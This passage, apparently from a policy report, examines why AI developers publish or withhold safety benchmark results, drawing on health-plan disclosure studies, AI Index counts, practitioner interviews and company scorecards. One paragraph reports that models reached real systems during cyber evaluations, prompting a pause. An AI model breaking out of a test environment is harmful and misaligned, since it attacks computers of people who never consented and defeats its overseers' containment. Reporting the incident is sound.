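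Jin also considers two reasons why nobody may want to disclose first. A cigarette company that advertises its brand as less addictive may remind smokers that all cigarettes are addictive, and so reduce its own sales. A firm may also have to spend money teaching customers what a new score means, which helps every rival that publishes later. The first HMO applications came from areas with a lot of competition. If the expense of teaching customers had been the main obstacle, they should have come from areas with little competition, where fewer rivals could benefit. But large employers helped explain NCQA's seal, whereas a new AI safety benchmark may depend more on its first entrants to explain its scores.

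### Are people suspicious enough of silence?

Unravelling seems to work better where everyone knows that a score exists. Jin describes her earlier research with Phillip Leslie on restaurants in Los Angeles County, where inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a hygiene grade card. Some cities required restaurants to display the card and others let them choose. Hygiene improved substantially under both rules, with little difference between them. Customers in the voluntary cities had good reason to distrust a restaurant that displayed no card, because it could not plausibly claim that it hadn't been inspected.

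Health-plan members had less opportunity to penalize plans that stopped publishing their scores. NCQA charged between $800 and $3,000 for HEDIS data and aimed the data mainly at employers, many of whom offered their staff only one plan. People who saw the data seem to have responded to overall ratings but not to individual measures. Many members may never have known that their plan had withdrawn its scores.

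*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment without these practical obstacles. Volunteers played a simple game in which a sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information. The theory predicts that they would disclose almost everything, because receivers would assume the worst about anything withheld. Without repeated feedback on their decisions, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

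Senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were correct on average. This suggests they stayed silent because it worked, not because they misunderstood the game.

Suppose that, in the five-firm example, publishing is free but customers value a silent firm at 2.5, however many firms have published. Firms 3, 4 and 5 publish. Firms 1 and 2 stay silent and charge 2.5 for products with an average quality of 1.5. Overly trusting customers can therefore be enough to stop unravelling, even without disclosure costs or doubts about who has a score.

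A company buying software for thousands of employees is probably more careful than a volunteer in a laboratory. But in a benchmark's first run, even a professional buyer has had no chance to learn from experience how systems without scores turn out.

### What applies to AI developers

The health-plan evidence applies most directly to benchmarks that let developers see their scores before deciding whether to publish. Many low-scoring plans withdrew even though they had already paid for the data, so making a safety test cheaper may not persuade a developer with a bad score to publish it. Parent companies also influenced plans' decisions, which is relevant to AI because a handful of companies develop most of the leading models. One policy decision at any of them could remove several systems from a benchmark at once.

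A similar study of AI would be very difficult because there are so few developers. Suppose eight developers publish safety scores and four later withdraw, three of them from the worse half of the table. Even if withdrawal had nothing to do with the scores, three or more of the four would come from the worse half 24% of the time. Researchers also could not rely on last year's score to judge a developer that has withdrawn, because the developer may have since replaced the model that was tested.

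AI developers also have less control than health plans over what outsiders can find out, because benchmark organisers can test many chatbots without the developers' help. Calculating a plan's HEDIS scores requires access to its records.

Customers have more reason to be suspicious when a developer ignores a questionnaire about its safety practices than when it skips a new benchmark. The developer knows what its practices are, but it may not know how its system would score.

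Large customers could have more influence than any of these rules. Accreditation cost HMOs tens of thousands of dollars, and they risked being publicly denied. Yet more HMOs chose accreditation than published their HEDIS scores, which was free, and some of their biggest customers had asked for accreditation. If major buyers of AI systems required a published safety score in their contracts, developers might accept similar costs and risks.

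## What AI developers choose to test and publish

Researchers who studied US health plans could see which plans had calculated their scores and then withheld them. AI developers leave no such record. The closest substitute is a set of tables in the AI Index, an annual review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The tables show which benchmarks developers have published results on for their leading models. In the 2026 edition, developers had published 57% of the possible results on capability benchmarks, which test skills such as maths and coding, but only 8% of those on safety benchmarks.

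Some developers may be hiding bad scores. Interviews with people who use and build benchmarks suggest another reason for not publishing results, which is that companies rely on their own safety tests because public ones rarely fit their products.

### Three years of counts

Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, a chapter of the AI Index, compared one flagship model from each of five developers: OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, and Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) each repeated the exercise with seven models. Adding up the ticks in their tables gives these totals:

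| Edition | Models | Capability results published | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| 2025 | 7 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |
| 2026 | 7 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

The 2024 figures are hard to compare with the later ones because the AI Index changed its list of safety benchmarks. The original five covered truthfulness, toxic language and bias. The most widely reported was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. According to Axios' *Responsible AI's yardstick mess* (2024), OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic reported it, while Google and Mistral did not. TruthfulQA was more popular with researchers than with developers. It appeared in 369 papers in 2023, more than any of the other four, but a year later Reuel said it had struggled to gain traction.

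The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same nine safety benchmarks, so a different selection of benchmarks doesn't explain the fall from 17 results to five. The next table breaks down the fall by developer.

| Developer | Safety results, 2025 edition | Safety results, 2026 edition | Capability results, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 (6 each for o1 and GPT-4.5) | 1 (GPT-5.2) | 8 |
| Anthropic | 3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 3 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 8 |
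| Google | 1 (Gemini 2.5) | 0 (Gemini 3) | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 1 (R1) | 0 (V3.2) | 6 |
| Meta | 0 (Llama 3.3) | 0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 3 |
| xAI | 0 (Grok-2) | 0 (Grok 4.1) | 0 |
| Mistral | Not included | 1 (Mistral 3 Large) | 3 |

OpenAI accounts for almost all of the decline. It had 11 fewer published results, partly because it had two models in the 2025 table and only one in the 2026 table. The other developers had five results for five models in 2025 and four results for six models in 2026. Most of them had never published many results, so the figures do not show an industry-wide move away from safety benchmarks.

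The list may also have made OpenAI look better than it should have in 2025, because it includes MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI's own collection in which one model tries to persuade another to give it money. A company is more likely to run a test its own staff wrote.

The 8% probably also understates how much developers publish about safety, because the AI Index updated its capability list in 2026 but not its safety list. The capability list gained recent tests such as FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, while the safety benchmarks that Stanford HAI gives dates for are all from 2024 or earlier. If a developer had moved to newer safety benchmarks, the index would not count those results.

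Even so, the table lets a buyer compare very little on safety. GPT-5.2's only safety result is on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks that no other developer reported. So of the 21 possible pairs among the seven models in the 2026 edition, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could share a safety benchmark, and they could share at most one. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have results on eight of the nine capability benchmarks, so any two of them share at least seven.

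These models date from late 2025 or earlier. The counts do not cover newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What an empty cell can mean

Reuel describes the 2024 method briefly. The researchers chose a flagship model from each developer and checked which benchmarks the developer had used to evaluate it. The appendix to Reuel's 2025 chapter explains the methods for its surveys and its count of conference papers, but not for the benchmark tables. Readers therefore cannot tell which company documents the researchers searched, or whether a result published months after a model's launch would have counted.

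A model may have an empty cell for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for several reasons. Its developer may never have run the test. It may have withheld a bad result, or left out a good one because it considered the test outdated. It may have tested the same hazard with its own prompts, which do not count as HarmBench. Or the AI Index researchers may have missed a published result. Only withholding a bad result would be selective disclosure of the kind seen among health plans.

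All three editions warn against assuming that developers with missing safety results do no safety testing. In 2024, Mistral had no results on any of the five safety benchmarks, but Reuel notes that all five developers mentioned internal safety tests. Stanford HAI says that leading developers run internal evaluations and red-teaming but rarely disclose them in a form outsiders can compare. Grok 4.1 has no results on any of the 18 benchmarks in the 2026 tables, so its missing safety results may reflect a general reluctance to publish results on these benchmarks.

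A tick shows only that a developer published a result, not whether the result was good or whether other developers with the same tick used the same grader, prompts and filters.

Outsiders could find out more by running the missing tests themselves on every model they can download or pay to use. They could then compare each model's rank on the benchmarks its developer reported with its rank on those the developer left out. Similar ranks would make selective disclosure an unlikely explanation for most of the missing results, but it would be much more likely if models consistently ranked lower on the unreported benchmarks. Even then, a developer might not have known about its model's bad scores, though the published results would still give buyers too favourable a picture.

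### How practitioners use benchmark scores

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Most had technical jobs, though the product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist.

All 19 people used benchmarks to compare models with each other. Researchers often treated a higher score as success in itself, since a paper on a new method may need a higher score to get published. People working on products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough to use, and they usually needed other evidence to decide.

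Bad scores had more influence than good ones. A research engineer said that a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a project, and a scientist described colleagues working late to fix a model whose scores had fallen shortly before release. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone base a product launch decision on a benchmark. These accounts are compatible if companies use scores to detect problems during development but rely on other evidence when deciding whether to release.

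Public benchmarks were particularly unsuited to safety decisions. One research scientist built his own safety tests because his company defined safety in its own policy, which no public benchmark covered. A policy researcher said comparing two models was feasible, but judging a model's absolute risk was much harder because people would use it in ways the test did not include. A PhD student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice scores did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings.

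Hardy and colleagues analysed these complaints using a theory that people adopt new technology when they expect it to be useful, find it easy to use, see that others expect them to use it, and have the infrastructure to support it. Public benchmarks generally met the last three conditions, but practitioners in product and policy work did not expect them to provide enough useful information. This suggests that making benchmarks easier to run would do little to increase their use.

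The researchers interviewed 19 people in September 2024, finding them through professional contacts, recommendations and social media. At least 16 were men. The study does not identify the participants' employers, so it cannot show how any particular AI developer makes decisions. Many participants were choosing or adapting models, which is a different task from deciding which scores to publish for a model they had developed.

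### What benchmark developers think happens to their work

*Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had built safety benchmarks. The interviews ran from November 2025 to January 2026, when four of the five worked in industry and one in academia. Their benchmarks and evaluations covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language.

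Participants thought safety benchmarks should be used to measure progress, compare companies and hold developers to account. But when the industry participants described how their own companies evaluated safety, they listed red-teaming, records of real conversations and user feedback, and did not mention published benchmarks. The companies kept changing their tests as new problems appeared.

Two participants doubted that benchmark scores meant much. One saw no clear consequences for a good or bad result, except that a company could say "oh, my product is okay". He thought companies often developed and publicised safety benchmarks as part of their public relations. The other had found many benchmarks inadequate and worried that they gave model developers a false sense of safety.

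A developer has little reason to seek a good benchmark score if no customer or other organization bases decisions on it. The developer may still have reason to worry about a poor score, because a journalist or competitor can quote it.

Participants also described disagreements about what counts as harmful, so a developer whose chatbot scores badly may sincerely believe that some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. The academic had asked mental-health experts to label harmful responses, and they struggled to agree even after training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Another participant thought disagreement was unavoidable because people in different countries have different ideas about which stereotypes are harmful.

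Leaked test material was a more immediate worry. One participant considered a prompt valid only until he shared it with someone, because AI companies would then train on it and their models would stop failing on it. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date and updated his benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

One benchmark author had intended to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he did not know whether anyone was using it. This could become a vicious circle in which companies ignore a benchmark, so its authors stop improving it, and it becomes less relevant to the companies. A new benchmark is especially vulnerable because it has no established users whose complaints could show its authors what to fix.

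Five interviews can reveal reasons that researchers had not thought of, but they cannot show how common those reasons are. If only 47% of all industry benchmark developers relied on internal tests instead of published ones, all four developers in a random sample would still do so about 5% of the time. The actual sample was not random, because Li and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and social media. They note that participants may have wanted to appear competent. They also found industry practitioners hard to recruit, and those who agreed to talk may have been more critical of benchmarks than those who did not, or more willing to criticise them openly.

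The two studies interviewed different groups, people who choose models and people who build safety benchmarks, but both groups described turning to internal tests when they had to make an important decision. That agreement is more persuasive than either study alone, though it comes from only 24 interviews.

### The missing context for safety scores

The practitioners' complaints match what Yu and colleagues found when they examined 210 safety benchmarks. The table shows how many provided the kinds of context a company would need to act on a score.

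| What the benchmark provided | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An acknowledgement of uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Definitions or measures grounded in an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Documentation of blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| A distinction between levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| A principled justification for those levels | 14 | 7% |

Most acknowledgements of uncertainty were disclaimers, which do not help a buyer decide whether the difference between failure rates of 2% and 3% matters. Without severity levels, the buyer also cannot tell whether the failures were minor or disastrous. And 68% of the benchmarks tested one prompt and one answer at a time, although people have long conversations with many products.

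Even rough data can be put in context. Yu and colleagues, for example, extended their estimates of unsafe answers in real use to include the cost of the resulting harm. They put the annual liability of a medium-sized platform on the order of $10,000. The true figure could be very different, and an average would be a poor guide to rare disasters. But a manager can compare a dollar estimate with the cost of a filter, which is impossible with a failure rate alone.

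A public benchmark can also reflect company rules. AIR-Bench 2024 derives its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 corporate policies, so a company can see which results relate to its obligations. This partly answers the research scientist's objection that public tests ignore his employer's policy. Realism remains a problem because an AI model wrote most of the prompts, with human review, and each test is a single exchange.

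### Reasons developers state and reasons outsiders infer

Companies seldom explain why a particular result is missing. AILuminate's opt-out list, for instance, names three systems without giving their providers' reasons. Mistral has objected to a safety index, but most explanations come from anonymous practitioners or from researchers examining the missing results.

| Reason | Who gives it | What the evidence covers |
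|---|---|---|
| The test may not measure safety well | Practitioners and benchmark developers | Interviews by Hardy and colleagues and Li and colleagues |
| The test does not fit the product or company policy | Practitioners | Interviews by Hardy and colleagues |
| Models may have trained on the test material | Benchmark developers | Interviews by Li and colleagues |
| Testing costs too much | Practitioners and benchmark developers | Human evaluation and updates to benchmarks, not entry to a public benchmark |
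| Most models already score well | Benchmark developers; outside researchers also infer it | Interviews by Li and colleagues; inference by Reuel |
| The result would look bad | Outside researchers, by inference | Suggested by Reuel |

Several of these reasons apply equally to capability benchmarks, which developers publish readily. The software developer interviewed by Hardy and colleagues called questions in MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, irrelevant or wrong. Yet Stanford HAI lists MMLU among the tests that almost all leading developers report, which suggests that doubts about a benchmark's quality are not enough to stop them from publishing results.

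Leaked questions are also a weak explanation for why companies leave out safety results. They usually raise a model's score, which makes publishing more attractive to a company that only wants good publicity. A careful company might refuse to publish an inflated score, but it would have the same reason to leave out capability results.

Cost is also an unconvincing explanation for missing results on simple tests. Practitioners found public benchmarks easy to run, and a company that can afford to train a leading AI model can afford to send it a few thousand prompts. Paying experts to judge the answers, or testing a model on tasks where it uses tools for hours, is much more expensive. Cost may therefore explain missing results on elaborate safety tests better than it explains those on the AI Index's list.

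Poor fit and fear of a bad result are more plausible reasons because both affect safety benchmarks more than capability benchmarks. Companies agree on the answer to a maths problem, but not always on when a chatbot should refuse a request. Similarly, Stanford HAI says a fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may not work for medical diagnosis. It considers resistance to jailbreaks easier to compare across products, yet developers vary widely in whether and how they report it. Differences between products are therefore a weaker excuse for inconsistent reporting on jailbreaks.

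Capability scores, like MLPerf's speed records, are also easier to advertise than safety scores. The evidence does not show how often this affects what companies publish, and companies have an incentive to give a technical reason instead. Internal testing alone does not explain why a company would not publish safety scores, because it can use its own tests to decide whether to release a model and still publish a result on a public benchmark.

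### When the test itself is dangerous

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026 because models had reached real systems during such tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These evaluations test how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They have since resumed.

In a cyber evaluation, the model can run programs and send commands to other computers, so the organiser has to build an imitation network and cut it off from the real one. A mistake in that separation can let the model attack the computers of someone who never agreed to take part. Most chatbot benchmarks do not carry this risk. For example, a dangerous answer to an AILuminate prompt goes to a grader, and nobody acts on it.

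A missing cyber result from the period of the halt is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic expected its models to score. Testing was unsafe partly because the models were able to break into systems. A model too weak to do so would have been safe to test even on a badly isolated network. Better isolation can remove this reason for not taking part, but hiding entrants' names or offering them a private preview of their scores would not.

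A company could still use the danger of testing as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. Outsiders can partly check this by asking what went wrong, what the company has changed and when it will allow testing again. Anthropic's evaluations resumed within months, which makes safety a more credible explanation for the pause than it would be if they had stopped indefinitely.

### Audits that do not require a benchmark

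Lawmakers have begun to require some outside examination that developers could previously decline. Under Illinois' SB 315, large frontier developers, the biggest companies working on the most advanced AI models, must undergo annual independent audits from 2028.

But a developer required to undergo audits could have one every year without ever submitting a model to AILuminate, and two developers could satisfy their auditors with evidence from different tests. For buyers, such an audit is more like a health plan's accreditation than its published quality scores. It can establish whether a company meets a set of requirements, but buyers cannot tell which of two audited models is safer unless companies also publish results on the same tests.

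## Company scorecards: who answers the questions

The organiser of a public scorecard relies on what companies publish and are willing to tell it, because it can't require them to hand over records as an auditor can. Two well-known scorecards rate AI companies this way. University researchers produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much each company discloses. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, produces the AI Safety Index, which grades how responsibly companies behave.

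Companies that don't cooperate tend to score badly on both the transparency index and the safety index, but for different reasons. Withholding information is the fault that the researchers set out to measure in the transparency index, whereas a company that withholds it in the safety index could have either good or bad practices.

### Three editions of the transparency index

A foundation model is a large AI model that companies use to build chatbots and other products. The transparency index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering how a developer built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. For example, a developer can earn one point for disclosing how much energy it used in training, regardless of the amount.

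Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

| Edition | Developers asked for a report | Reports supplied | Developers scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | None | None | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 23 | 7 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

The average rose by 21 points and then fell by 17. Neither change is a good measure of how much more or less open the industry became.

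In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, scored it and let developers challenge the scores. In 2024 they kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which could include information they had never made public. On average, each developer added new information on 16.6 indicators. If each addition earned a point, the 2024 average without them would have been about 41, only four points higher than in 2023.

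The public gained from the new disclosures, which included several developers' first statements of how much computing power they had used in training. But the 2023 average was based on what researchers could find without help, while the 2024 average was based on what developers would disclose when asked. Some points were also easy to earn. Several companies gained credit on data labour by stating that they had not paid people to create training data.

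The 2024 edition also left out developers that refused to take part. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the researchers contacted 19 developers, and the average covers only the 14 that supplied reports. Including the other five would probably have lowered it.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has reversed. At least four things lowered the average score, and companies becoming less open is only one of them.

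About half of the fall comes from the choice of companies. The researchers scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and these four averaged 21.5. The nine companies that were also in the 2024 edition averaged about 49. Five other companies left the list after 2024, which raised or lowered the average depending on their old scores.

The indicators also changed. Of the 100 in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and nine were the same. Many of the altered ones were stricter. A developer could once earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore lose points. Other changes made points easier to earn. For example, a developer had to name only its five largest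 sources of data instead of all of them.

Participation fell at the same time. In 2024, 74% of the companies contacted supplied a report, compared with 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary. The researchers themselves wrote reports for six companies they considered too important to leave out. Those six averaged 25 points, while the seven that supplied their own reports averaged 54.

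This gap exaggerates the value of supplying a report, because companies that value openness are more likely both to write one and to have information to disclose in it. Changes in individual companies' scores also vary too much for participation to be the main explanation. Anthropic and Mistral stopped supplying reports after 2024, but Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37. Meta, IBM and Writer supplied reports in both years, but Meta lost 29 points while IBM and Writer improved.

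There is direct evidence that some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training in 2024, but none of these in 2025. This is a more reliable sign than the average because it compares the same kind of information from the same company.

A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies in both editions. This would remove the effects of new questions and companies, but nine questions are too few to represent the whole subject. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), aimed to show whether developers became more or less transparent over time, but also announced that later versions would adjust the indicators. These aims conflict because changing the indicators to keep up with the technology makes new results harder to compare with earlier ones.

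### Objections to the first edition

Amazon received 12 points in 2023, the lowest score in any edition. According to Axios' *AI developers are failing on transparency, new index shows* (2023), Amazon objected that it was too early to judge the transparency of its model, Titan Text, which was still in private preview. The objection is reasonable for indicators about how people use a model, because a product in preview has few users, but weaker for indicators about training data, because Amazon already knew what data it had used.

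Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), who were involved in open AI development, made a more fundamental criticism. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which the research group EleutherAI also published, they argued that the index defined transparency in a way that suited technology companies. They accused the researchers behind the index of making factual errors, being biased against openly released models, giving too much weight to things that companies could easily fix on paper, and not engaging with reasonable criticism.

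The critics rescored BLOOM-Z, an open model in the index, and gave it 85%. The highest official score for any model that year was 54%, so the two sides' scores for BLOOM-Z differed by at least 31 points, more than the average score rose between 2023 and 2024. The critics had an interest in a good result for open models, but a gap this large suggests that the scores depended heavily on how the researchers read each indicator and what evidence they found.

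The researchers have responded mainly by changing their method. The 2024 edition let developers supply evidence that an outside search might miss. For 2025, Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions awarded points for disclosures that were not useful, which partly concedes the complaint about easy fixes. They also began to require public code and prompts before counting an evaluation as reproducible. They attribute these changes to lessons from earlier editions and from talking to companies, so it is unclear whether the critique influenced them.

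### How companies get a grade in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey of about 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The overall score is the average of the six grades on the US scale, where A+ is worth 4.3 and F is worth zero.

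The experts judge companies against fixed standards, not against each other, but they can give more weight to the indicators they consider most important. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence but not how a particular piece of it affected a grade.

The table gives the grades for the two latest editions and shows which companies answered the survey.

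| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Answered, winter 2025 | Grade and score, summer 2026 | Answered, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | Yes | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D | No | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | Possibly | D− (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | Possibly | D− (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D | Yes | F (0.65) | No |
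| DeepSeek | D | Possibly | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F (0.33) | No |

The three Chinese companies are marked "Possibly" because exactly one of them answered in winter 2025. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reports five respondents among the eight companies rated. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not respond, so four of the five respondents were American.

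Press coverage of the 2026 results is inconsistent about the lower ranks. An AFP article in The Straits Times, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, lists DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth in one paragraph but places DeepSeek just behind seventh-placed xAI in another. The institute's table ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

In summer 2026, the five companies that answered the questions took the top five places. They averaged 1.83, and the four that didn't answer averaged 0.58. Answering did not guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

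Changes in rank between editions also seem to favour companies that answer. Meta started answering and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped and fell from fourth to seventh. But other changes may also explain these moves. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, which sets out how it will handle dangerous abilities in its models. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. The institute had also just added an indicator on safety incidents, so xAI's grade would probably have fallen even if it had answered every question.

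### What a missing answer does to a score

The two indexes treat missing information differently, for example when a company hasn't disclosed a whistleblowing policy, which says how employees can report wrongdoing and how the company will protect them. The transparency index gives a point for disclosing such a policy, so a company that doesn't disclose one correctly gets no point, whether or not the policy exists.

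The safety index also assesses how good the policy is. Suppose one company has an excellent policy on its internal website and another has none. If neither publishes anything or answers the survey, the reviewers have the same evidence for both, and any grade based on it will be wrong for at least one. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

By summer 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. Google DeepMind and Meta shared details through the survey or had published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Sixteen of the survey questions concern whistleblowing, so a company that keeps its policy private and ignores the survey loses its best chance to get credit for that policy.

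Missing evidence can also help a company. On another indicator, which covers companies' whistleblowing records, reviewers criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba over reported incidents. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. A lack of reports could mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak. All three companies still got an F for governance.

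How reviewers treat one gap in the evidence can change a company's grade. The governance area has four indicators. Suppose reviewers weigh them equally, and a company deserves a C, worth 2.0, on three of them but there is no evidence for the fourth. If reviewers treat the gap as an F, worth 0, the average is 1.5, or D+. If they ignore the gap, the average is 2.0, or C. If the missing evidence would have earned an A, worth 4.0, the correct average is 2.5, or C+.

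Counting the gap as F encourages companies to answer, but it makes silence look like bad practice. Ignoring it lets companies hide their worst answers without penalty. An organiser could avoid both problems by publishing the range, here D+ to C+, to show readers how much of a low grade came from missing evidence.

The institute also counts taking part in the survey as a separate indicator, so a silent company can lose credit twice. This indicator is one of ten in the area of information sharing, which is one of six areas. With equal weights, it would make up one-sixtieth of the overall score, and moving from F to A+ on it would add about 0.07 points. That is seven times the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and it could have been enough to lift xAI from F to D−, which starts at 0.7. The actual effect could be larger or smaller because reviewers choose their own weights.

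The transparency index offers more direct evidence of what companies gain by responding. Wan and colleagues sent each of the 13 companies its initial scores, including those that had not supplied a report. Companies then clarified, corrected or updated their information on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.7 points, from about 31 initially to about 41 in the final results. Both scores cover the same companies and indicators, so most of the rise must come from the companies' responses, though the researchers also made a few changes to keep their scoring consistent.

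Some missing evidence is public but hard to find. For the six companies without their own reports, the researchers searched for information themselves and also ran an AI agent. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. Not every discovery would have changed a score. The researchers had already made two earlier editions, so a less experienced organiser would probably miss more.

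Companies also have reasons not to answer candidly. The institute publishes survey responses in full and has to assume they are true, because it can't check them. In 2026, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside safety tests related to its internal use of new models, and it indicated that testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The report criticises this and recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks earlier. Other companies may have done the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism by disclosing nothing. OpenAI still shared the top grade for risk assessment, so its candour does not seem to have hurt it much.

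### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last when the institute rated it for the first time in July 2026. The company told AFP that the framework did not suit the way it develops AI models. Mistral is known for open models, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly offer access to models they run themselves.

Some indicators favour companies that keep control of their models. One is whether developers stop customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once people have their own copy. Others depend on a company's opinions about policy. For example, the institute gives credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could have careful safety practices and still reject that proposal.

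Mistral is also in the index partly because of where it is based. The institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models, but it wants at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. If Mistral's models are less capable than the leading companies' models, it has a better excuse than they do for not having detailed plans to control extremely powerful AI.

These points cannot explain all of Mistral's result. A developer of open models can publish a whistleblowing policy, set up a safety framework and answer a survey as easily as a developer of closed ones. Z.ai, which also produces open models, answered the survey. Mistral also finished near the bottom of the 2025 transparency index, where companies with open models scored better on average than those with closed ones. The Mistral model assessed there, Mistral Medium 3, was closed.

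Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that he was "very disappointed" by Mistral's last place and that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey. By his account, Mistral had a chance to contribute, but that doesn't settle whether the indicators suit open models. The survey would have been a good place for Mistral to argue that they don't, because the institute would have published its response beside those of its competitors.

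### Did publishing the ratings bring in more companies?

The Future of Life Institute hopes its index will create "reputational pressure", according to its two-page summary. If that pressure affected participation, more companies should answer the questions after seeing their rivals' grades.

The number of respondents stayed at five between winter 2025 and summer 2026, but the participation rate fell from 63% to 56% because the institute rated one more company. Tegmark told Fortune in December 2025 that the industry had begun to take the index more seriously, and Meta's decision to answer the next survey fits that view. But reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to AI risk had changed after a leadership reshuffle, which could explain the decision equally well. xAI had answered earlier surveys but stopped after finishing fourth, so a respectable rank was not enough to keep it participating.

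Companies initially seemed willing to cooperate with the transparency index. Eight of the ten developers rated in 2023 supplied reports for 2024, counting Hugging Face, which took part jointly with two partners. The eight included Amazon and AI21 Labs, which had received only 12 and 25 points in 2023. Their low scores evidently did not deter them and may have given them a reason to cooperate.

The participation rate fell in 2025. All seven companies that supplied reports that year had also done so in 2024, so no new company had joined them, even after two rounds of published scores. Some former participants were no longer eligible or had left the field, but Microsoft declined, Stability AI did not reply, and Anthropic and Mistral left the work to the researchers. The rate also fell because the researchers invited more companies, including several that had never taken part.

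Among the companies that declined, one said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The second excuse is plausible, since a company had four to six weeks to gather information on 100 indicators from different departments and get permission to release it.

Another company said that this type of transparency was not appropriate for businesses that sell mainly to other businesses, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM advertises its models' governance and safety to these customers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products.

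## Face analysis: audited companies and an absent one

A company can keep its practices private by ignoring a scorecard's questionnaire, but it cannot easily stop researchers from testing a product that anyone can buy. In 2017 two researchers tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii without asking the companies to take part. A repeat of the test in August 2018 found that all three products had improved. It also covered Amazon, whose product did badly. Amazon disputed the result, but it had not submitted its software to the US government's test of face recognition.

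### Four groups of faces

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers, programs that label a face as male or female. The companies sold them through online interfaces, so the researchers could send in photographs and record the answers as any customer would. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on an existing gender benchmark.

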